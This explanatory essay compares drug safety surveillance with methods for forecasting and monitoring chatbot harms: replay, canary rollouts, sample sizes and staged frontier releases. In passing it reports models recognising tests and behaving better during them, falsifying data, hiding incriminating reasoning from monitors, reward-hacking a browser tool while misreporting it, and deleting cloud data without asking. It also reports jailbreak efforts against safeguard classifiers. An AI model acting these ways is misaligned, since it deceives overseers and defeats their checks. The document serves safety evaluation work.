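Merck had strong reasons to prefer the reassuring interpretation, and there is some evidence of how it acted on them. Krumholz, Hines and colleagues, who had seen internal documents while working on lawsuits at the request of patients suing the company, write in *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) that some of Merck's scientists worried early in the drug's development that it might harm the heart. MDedge reports that Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and associates, who also used data released through litigation, concluded that Merck's placebo trials, taken together,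 would have revealed the risk in 2001. Merck said their methods were flawed.

In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million to resolve US criminal charges and civil claims over its painkiller Vioxx. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion*, Merck agreed to plead guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The guilty plea did not cover the allegation that Merck's representatives misled people about the drug's heart safety, which was part of a civil settlement.

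### Looking for cases in medical records

Spontaneous reports contributed almost nothing to the discovery of rofecoxib's heart risk. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's international database. The first report linking rofecoxib to an acute heart attack arrived in late 2003, and the statistical signal crossed the usual threshold in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. The database eventually held 2,422 such reports, 93% of them about heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Their listed search terms omit plain "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed some earlier reports, but the general pattern makes sense because older people with arthritis often have heart attacks and few doctors would think to blame a painkiller.

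Active surveillance avoids this problem because investigators look for cases themselves. The best-known example is the FDA's Sentinel system, which was created in 2008 and covered 178 million people by 2016. It searches insurance and medical records, which show who received a drug and who later went to hospital, whether or not anyone suspected a connection.

Two studies tested whether such a system would have detected rofecoxib's heart risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues used European records covering about 30 million people and found a strong signal by the third quarter of 2000, with heart attacks 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use. Their method did not adjust for other differences between users and non-users. They also estimate that delays in obtaining records could have postponed detection by six months to a year.

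Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on British records. In the first, they compared rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who did not. Current use raised the risk by 18%, and the effect became statistically clear after three years of sales. In the second, they compared each patient's rofecoxib use just before the event with the same person's use in earlier months. This method removes differences between people, and it showed a clear effect after two years, with a risk nearly four times as high. It may exaggerate the effect, however, because rofecoxib was becoming more popular, so patients were more likely to be taking it in later months anyway. Both analyses were also done in hindsight, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick this signal out from those for thousands of other combinations of drugs and illnesses.

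Drug makers also have to review the evidence on a schedule. In the US, they send the FDA safety reports every three months for the first three years after approval and usually once a year after that. These reports keep the FDA informed about old products as well as new ones, though what it learns from them still depends on what the company chooses to emphasise.

### Responses short of withdrawal

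Regulators can respond to a signal by changing the drug's label, as the FDA did with rofecoxib in 2002. A stronger response is a boxed warning at the top of the prescribing information. After the rofecoxib withdrawal, an FDA expert committee recommended boxed warnings and an end to consumer advertising for two similar Pfizer drugs, celecoxib and valdecoxib. The FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, according to *Getting It Right*, an article on clinical trials.

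Restricted distribution keeps a dangerous but useful drug available under conditions. Isotretinoin, for example, treats acne but causes severe birth defects, so US pharmacies can dispense it only to patients enrolled in a programme that requires pregnancy tests for those who could become pregnant. Regulators can also recommend a temporary halt while they collect data, as CDC did with RotaShield, or seek a permanent withdrawal.

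Milder responses leave more people exposed. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues studied, rofecoxib use peaked in early 2004, almost two years after the US label gained its warning. A chatbot company has similar options, such as notifying users, removing a feature, keeping a release at 10% of users, or rolling it back. It has less reason than a drug regulator to start with the mildest option, because it can usually return users to the previous version.

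### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) recommends applying these methods to AI through independent trials of widely used chatbots, evaluation for public health effects before release, and a public register where users, relatives and health professionals can report harm. Such a register would cover every company's products and accept complaints about problems that graders were not set up to detect. For example, one user complained publicly about Microsoft's Bing chatbot more than two months before its launch. Some laws already require AI developers to report serious incidents to governments, but ordinary users and their doctors have no equivalent of VAERS.

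Copying the drug system directly would be difficult, partly because chatbot models change more often than drugs do. A rofecoxib tablet in 2004 was the same product as one in 1999, so researchers could combine evidence from different years. VAERS took ten months to collect 15 reports about RotaShield, and a company may replace its chatbot's model several times in that period. Each report about a chatbot would need to identify the model version, system prompt and memory settings, which most users don't know. The company could attach these details automatically if people reported through the chatbot itself.

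Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that monitoring should be organised around models' capabilities. This may suit chatbots better than a register organised by product name, because the same weakness can appear in many tasks. Drug regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions and patients. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health* (2025) warns that nobody can track uses of medical language models outside their approved purposes. A general chatbot has no approved purposes, so there is no list of expected uses against which to judge its risks.

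In other ways a chatbot company is much better placed than the FDA. It knows how many conversations its model has had, so it can calculate how often a behaviour occurs and doesn't need a reporting ratio. A randomised canary is also closer to a trial like APPROVe than to spontaneous reporting, but it covers millions of people and produces results within days.

But a company's logs usually end with the conversation. They can show that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medicine, but not whether the person stopped or became ill. A user who stops writing because they are in hospital looks the same in the logs as one who has lost interest.

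Psychological harm is especially hard to trace. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that sycophancy and false statements from chatbots may combine with a user's existing vulnerabilities to encourage delusions. They call this mechanism provisional. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of published cases, found too few cases to establish cause or frequency, and some of the patients already had psychiatric problems. Much of the other evidence comes from press reports, which *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviews. Counts of news stories, like the surge of rofecoxib reports after 2004, rise with public interest whether or not the harm increases.

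Delusions and depression look more like rofecoxib's harms than RotaShield's, because they were common long before chatbots, develop slowly and have many causes. A register could collect thousands of reports of them without showing whether chatbots had made them more common. A register would be more useful for sudden and unusual model behaviour, such as starting to threaten people.

Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor asks about a patient's history before prescribing, may notice when something goes wrong, and can stop the treatment. CDC halted most use of RotaShield by addressing the people who gave the vaccine. Prescriptions also leave a record of who took what and when, and both studies of rofecoxib depended on those records. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbot use, so a hospital may know that a patient became psychotic but not that he had spent the previous month talking to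 a chatbot every night. The chatbot company has records of the conversations but not of the diagnosis. To study chatbots the way Moslemzadeh and colleagues studied rofecoxib, researchers would need to link the two sets of records, with patients' permission.

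## How well can a company predict a model's behaviour before anyone uses it?

A chatbot company can look for faults in a new model before anyone uses it by replaying conversations that people had with the previous model and having the new one respond. Replay exposes no users to the faults, whereas drug trials and software canaries expose some. In a detailed test that OpenAI published in June 2026, replay predicted large changes in behaviour better than the company's standard safety test did, but a few of its estimates were badly wrong.

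### Why test scores are a poor guide to frequency

Companies normally test a model before release with evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method of scoring the answers. An evaluation can show that a model is capable of a serious failure, but it is much less useful for estimating how often that failure will happen.

One reason tests miss faults is that someone has to think of a fault before writing prompts to test for it. The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its tests before release.

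Test authors also choose difficult prompts on purpose. OpenAI's standard test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared its scores with what happened in use. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content in 6.7% of its answers on the test but in about 0.11% of replies to real users. For extremism, four successive models passed every prompt, so the test could not distinguish between them, but the rate in use rose from about 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

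Models can also recognise tests, and they may behave better during them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real users or evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often revealed that a transcript came from an evaluation.

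OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a newer model, shows how a good test result is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend.

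The blogger nostalgebraist has a different objection. If developers run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model and adjust the training until most snapshots pass, this process ensures that the version they release will pass. Its score is then weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Replay and shadow deployment

Replay uses ordinary messages in roughly their ordinary proportions, so it avoids much of this trouble. Shadow deployment does the same with live messages, which the company copies to the new model as they arrive. Users still see only the old model's answers.

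A shadow deployment can run on the machines that will serve the model after release, so it might catch a routing error like the one that affected Claude in 2025. Replay can easily miss that kind of fault, but it lets a company try several candidate models on the same conversations and gives the company time to remove personal details from them first.

Neither method can safely give the new model real tools, because it could still send an email even though nobody sees its answers. The methods also cannot show how a person would respond to the new model, because the person's next message was a response to the old one.

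### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its version of replay Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real service.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
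4. Fix the grader's instructions for every kind of misbehaviour on the list, including any that step 3 added, and count the cases. The share of replies with each fault is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and report how accurate the forecasts were.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using only the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and making up a tool's results.

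The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose a temporary chat for their most sensitive questions, so the forecasts could be less accurate for those conversations.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5 times, measured as the ratio between the forecast and true rates. For example, the error is 1.5 times if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000 replies and the true rate is 15, or the reverse.

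A company deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse. Replay and the standard test, Challenging Prompts, could be compared in 13 cases where the rate of a forbidden kind of content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where its score never changed.

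This comparison makes replay look somewhat better than it is, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much. Across all 27 cases, including small changes, replay was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times. Only four of the 13 large changes came from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the team worked out the other nine after those models were already in use.

Replay also largely solved the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, close to the 5.4% for real ones. Similar rates are expected, because everything in a replayed conversation except the last reply comes from a real one.

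The search for new faults in step 3 found one, "calculator hacking", which was introduced in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, meaning that a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The team found the behaviour by later running its search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the method would have revealed it before release.

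The same search found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The team concludes that no new misbehaviour is more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. But this assumes the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only evidence that the search works.

### Where the forecasts failed

A company could also forecast without testing the new model, by assuming that it will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than this assumption. The table gives some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

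| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

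Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for eight of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less.

For the formal test, the team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is *q* and *K* of *N* replies have the fault, the score is

−[*K* × ln *q* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *q*)] ÷ *N*,

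and lower is better. Averaged over the 20 behaviours, replay scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, replay would do at least this well about two times in three by chance.

Common faults carry the most weight in this score, so the average depends heavily on a few of them. Replay would have come out ahead without the fifth row, false facts, but would have done much worse without tool results, which it forecast very well. The result therefore doesn't show that replay is useless, but it gives a company little reason to trust any single number.

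The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. Replay had predicted that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast rate.

To find the cause of such errors, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. The team then compared that result with GPT-5.4's answers to the older GPT-5.2 conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote.

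The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will write.

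The age of the conversations also matters. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed system prompts during that time. The team now thinks using only the most recent conversations would have been better.

### Which predictions came before the outcomes

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, meaning the team filed them publicly in advance. The team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, but it improved the simulation after the release and filed new predictions on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

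The published results use the April predictions, which the team made without knowing the answers but after release. Only the March predictions could have informed a decision to launch. They did not beat the assumption of no change (*p* = 0.64), and their lead over Challenging Prompts could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13).

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in their figures for the rival methods, and both mistakes had favoured replay. Correcting them weakened the evidence for replay's April lead over Challenging Prompts, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047. The team says this result should not count as confirmation.

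OpenAI has used the method in several system cards. The card for GPT-5.6 Sol, from later in June, compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that faults affecting both simulations partly cancel out. OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%.

The card also gives a median simulation error of 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. But it includes no check of the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 (step 5), because OpenAI had changed its software too much for a fair comparison. Without that check, readers cannot tell whether the forecasts are improving. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff and from conversations that outsiders cannot see.

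### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying past conversations is harder when the model is an agent, because its next step depends on files and websites that have changed since then. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the company wants to predict.

OpenAI used a second model to simulate tool responses. For about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, it gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

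The GPT-5.6 card compares simulated results with real use. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. However, the newer judge was harder to fool and picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

In September, OpenAI ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be better behaved, but some of the drop could come from missed cases, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. The contents list of Astra's system card shows no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, whereas the GPT-5.6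 card has one.

### Can outsiders do it with public conversations?

Outside researchers lack OpenAI's records, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three recent models. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

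Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking when tested on WildChat conversations, at about the same rate as in real use, even though the models in the original conversations did not do it. The forecasts were only slightly worse on average when the grader could not see the models' written reasoning, which an outsider would not have access to.

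The method works much less well for faults involving tools and long tasks. By one measure, Sheahan and Carroll's errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside group could use WildChat to compare how models handle simple chats, but it would need newer data to judge agents.

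### What replay cannot see

OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For the imaginary chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a fault in one of every 200,000 would occur 500 times a day. A fault in one of every ten million would occur about ten times a day, but a replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

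A larger replay would help. In the medicine example, the company needed 20 million conversations with real users to show that the new version was worse. It could instead replay 20 million old conversations without putting anyone at risk, if it were willing to pay for the computing.

Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. For example, if the company included conversations about medicine at 100 times their normal frequency, it would count each fault it found in them as one hundredth of a fault. This only works if the company can guess which kinds of conversation are likely to produce the fault.

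Past conversations do not show how people will change their habits when they get a new model, and more computing does not fix this. People may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one, or make requests that depend on a new tool. They might also confide more in a warmer chatbot, and a replay of conversations with its colder predecessor would not show this.

Replay also tests one reply at a time. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the test can't show how the new model's own answers would affect the rest of a conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but its graders labelled only the final reply, so they were poorly suited to finding harm that builds up gradually. Emotional reliance was three times as common as forecast. This limit may be part of the reason, though faults in the simulation could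 also explain it.

OpenAI tests for slow harms separately, by having simulated users hold long conversations with the model. OpenAI reports that on the self-harm version, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed its safety policy, compared with 97.7% of GPT-5.4's. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, so the scores cannot show how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

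## Who should get a new model first, how many people, and for how long?

Replay cannot show how people respond to a new model, so some people have to use it first. To find faults it did not foresee, a company should start with a random share of its users, which has to be larger to catch rarer faults. A company worried about misuse starts instead with people or organisations it trusts, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did with their strongest models in 2026.

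### How many conversations a comparison needs

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 conversations with the old version of a chatbot go badly, and the company wants to know whether the new version has raised that to 20. It assigns users at random to two equal groups. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good, counting differences in either direction, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If *p* is the old rate and *q* the new one, each group needs

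*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)²

conversations. With *p* = 0.0001 and *q* = 0.0002, that is about 235,000. The company should then expect roughly 24 bad conversations in one group and 47 in the other.

The formula treats every conversation as independent, but some people are much more likely than others to have bad ones, perhaps because they are ill or often ask about dangerous subjects. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. For a rare fault, a correlation of 0.1 means that someone who has had one bad conversation has about a 10% chance of a bad one each other time. If each person contributes *m* conversations, the company must multiply *n* by

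1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

With 20 conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group now needs about 680,000 conversations, from 34,000 people.

A test with 5,000 people on each version would detect the doubling only about one time in five. At 20 conversations per person, each group would produce 100,000 conversations, but these would provide only as much information as about 34,000 independent ones.

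Large services can do far better. The table uses the imaginary chatbot with 100 million users who each hold one conversation a day. It assumes a canary of 1% of users, a control group of the same size, and a correlation of 0.1 between conversations from the same user.

| Bad conversations per 100,000 (old version, new version) | Independent conversations needed per group | Time at 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
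| 100, 200 | 23,500 | 35 minutes |
| 10, 20 | 235,000 | 6 hours |
| 1, 2 | 2.4 million | 3 days |
| 10, 12 | 4.3 million | 7 days |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 23.5 million | Never |

The last row is "never" because repeat conversations with the same people add less and less information. At this correlation, a million people can provide at most the equivalent of 10 million independent conversations, however long they keep talking. For very rare faults, a company therefore has to widen the canary instead of waiting longer. With 10% of users, the same comparison would take about three days.

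Smaller tests can be inconclusive even for common outcomes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb replaced its customer support assistant, which handles millions of conversations a month. Engineers replayed past requests through the new system, then ran an A/B test on a small fraction of live traffic. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human agent rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 12. If the true gain was 5.1 points, the test would have needed about four times as many customers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

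This arithmetic assumes that the company can tell bad conversations from good ones. People can't read 235,000 transcripts, so a grader has to label them. Suppose it catches every bad conversation but also flags one good conversation in 1,000. The doubling of bad conversations then raises the number of flags only from 110 to 120 per 100,000, and detecting it takes about 1.8 million conversations per group, nearly eight times as many as before.

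The problem is worse if the new version's style makes the grader less accurate. If the grader wrongly flags 1.1 good conversations in 1,000 on the new version instead of 1, flags rise by the same 10 per 100,000 although nothing has gone wrong. A larger canary would only make the company more confident in the mistake. Staff could find the error by reading the flagged conversations, about 540 in the 235,000-conversation test, but they would not see the bad conversations the grader had missed.

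For the largest services, labelling errors, the time a harm takes to develop, and differences between the cohort and other users usually limit a canary before the number of users does.

### Checking the results before the end

A company watching for harm will check the results every day instead of waiting for the planned number of conversations, and repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If it compares two equally good versions and applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced looks, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. With 20 looks, the chance is about 25%. Random variation can produce a significant result at any look, but the risk grows by less than five percentage points per look because later looks include the earlier data.

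Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a company can keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% by acting only when the *p*-value is below about 0.016. Alternatively, it can set a very strict limit at the first look and relax it to nearly the usual 0.05 by the last. Many drug trials use the second method because it adds only about 3% to the maximum size of the trial, versus about 23% for the constant limit. For a chatbot canary, the constant limit seems better because extra conversations are easy to collect and the company can catch a serious early problem sooner.

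The sequential probability ratio test lets the company look after every conversation. It compares how likely the results would be if the rate had doubled with how likely they would be if it had not changed. Suppose the company knows the old rate, 10 per 100,000, from the millions of people still on the old version. If the canary has produced *k* bad conversations out of *n*, the ratio is approximately

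2ᵏ × e^(−*n*/10,000).

Each bad conversation doubles the ratio, and each good one reduces it slightly. The company raises the alarm if the ratio reaches 16 (80% ÷ 5%) and concludes that the rate has not doubled if it falls to 0.21 (20% ÷ 95%). After 50,000 conversations, when the old version would have produced five bad ones on average, 12 or more trigger the alarm and four or fewer lead the company to conclude that the rate has not doubled. With any number in between, the test continues. If the rate has doubled, the test takes about 50,000 conversations on average. One person with several bad conversations could trigger the alarm, so counting affected people is safer than counting bad conversations.

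The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between CDC and large US health providers, uses a version of this test to check medical records about once a week after a new vaccine comes into use. This version doesn't require anyone to guess the size of the increase beforehand. In 2008 the partnership found that toddlers had more seizures caused by fever after a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox than after earlier vaccines. A later study estimated one extra seizure for every 2,300 children who got the combined vaccine instead of two separate injections.

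### Harms that take longer than the canary

Six hours can produce enough conversations to detect a doubling, but a six-hour release that starts at noon in California misses the European working day. A canary should run for at least a full day. A week is better because it includes a weekend, when people may want company from a chatbot more than help with work.

Some harms take even longer to appear. If it takes a month of daily conversations for someone to become dependent on a chatbot, a three-day canary will find no cases, even if it includes ten million people. Similarly, the two groups in the APPROVe trial of rofecoxib looked alike for the first 18 months.

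A company can deal with this by releasing the new version to 99% of users and keeping a random 1% on the old one for several months. It should compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. Otherwise, a model that drove away its unhappiest users would get better results because they were no longer counted.

Keeping a comparison group on the old model is expensive because the company has to run two models. People in the group also miss out on improvements, which is hard to justify if the new version fixes a safety problem. Companies also replace models so often that a three-month comparison may cover several releases. It could then show that users had become more dependent, but not which release was responsible.

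Early results can also exaggerate an effect. People may use a new model heavily for a few days because they are curious, or rate it badly because they were used to the old one. Engineers can check for this novelty effect by plotting the difference between the groups against days since each person first got the new model. Curiosity should fade within a week or two. Dependence would grow over time, and a company that ended the test after one week could mistake early dependence for healthy enthusiasm.

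### People the first cohort leaves out

Volunteers are the easiest first cohort to find, but probably the least informative about ordinary faults. They tend to be confident with technology and interested in AI. Teenagers may not be allowed to join, and people in a crisis are unlikely to volunteer.

Suppose a fault occurs only when users are in severe distress, and such conversations are a tenth as common among volunteers as among users in general. If the rate of bad conversations would rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000 among users in general, it would rise only from 1 to 2 per 100,000 among volunteers, and the company would need ten times as many conversations to detect the rise. If no volunteer is ever in severe distress, the company can't detect the fault among volunteers, however many conversations it collects.

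Starting with paying customers causes a milder form of the same problem. Vetted users differ more from the general public than paying customers do. For example, OpenAI requires individuals who apply to Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, to be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key.

A random cohort includes groups roughly in proportion to their size, but small groups remain hard to study. If 0.1% of users write in a particular language, a 1% canary on the imaginary service collects only 1,000 of their conversations a day. At that rate, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 in that language alone would take at least 235 days. The company could put a larger share of those users in the canary or accept less certainty about them.

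It would be better to release a new model to adults first and then give minors their own staged rollout, with a smaller first cohort and stricter triggers. If minors were left out of the early stages to protect them and had no rollout of their own, they would first use the new version at full release, when nobody knows how it behaves with them.

### Testing on people who have not been told

Users in a random canary usually don't know they are in one. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether the mix of positive and negative posts affected their moods. The results caused a public outcry when they came out in 2014, and the journal's editors expressed concern that people might not have given informed consent or had a chance to opt out.

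The main argument for canaries without individual consent is that the alternative exposes more people. A company that gives an update to everyone at once hasn't asked them either, and it has no control group to help it detect harm. This argument is persuasive when the company honestly expects the new version to be at least as good and is ready to withdraw it. It does not justify making a chatbot more flattering for some users to see how much longer they stay, or continuing an experiment after the company has good reason to think it is harming a group of users.

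Accepting the terms of service is weak evidence of consent, because few people read them. Asking everyone for explicit permission would turn a random cohort into a group of volunteers. A company could avoid most of this problem by telling all its users that it tests changes on random groups, showing them which version they have, and letting them opt out of early releases. It would have to remove people who opt out before assigning groups at random, so that neither group included them. The results would then describe only those willing to take part, which would matter little if very few people opted out.

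### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

This sampling doesn't help when a company fears that a few users will misuse a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

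They were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where possible. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also planned to try its new safeguards first on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which was less dangerous, so that any gaps in the safeguards would do less damage. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, despite the restrictions on access.

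Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Some of these ratings came from the model, and they were often too high. Security firms or Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 such flaws in open-source software and found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

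The partners also learned that repairs could not keep up with reports of flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and organisations that maintain open-source software. They had fixed 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not yet have safeguards strong enough for general release and knew of no other developer that did.

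### Claude Fable 5

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged that its safeguards were strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has classifiers that check users' requests. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice.

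Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the company initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so the average doesn't reflect what a biologist would have experienced. It also began to require that all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' data, be stored for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

Before the launch, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

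Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic had staged the riskiest abilities carefully, but the rest of the model reached an enormous number of users within three days. It also planned a gradual rollout for subscribers, with free access until 22 June and extra charges after that, but did so because it was short of computing capacity.

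### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards.

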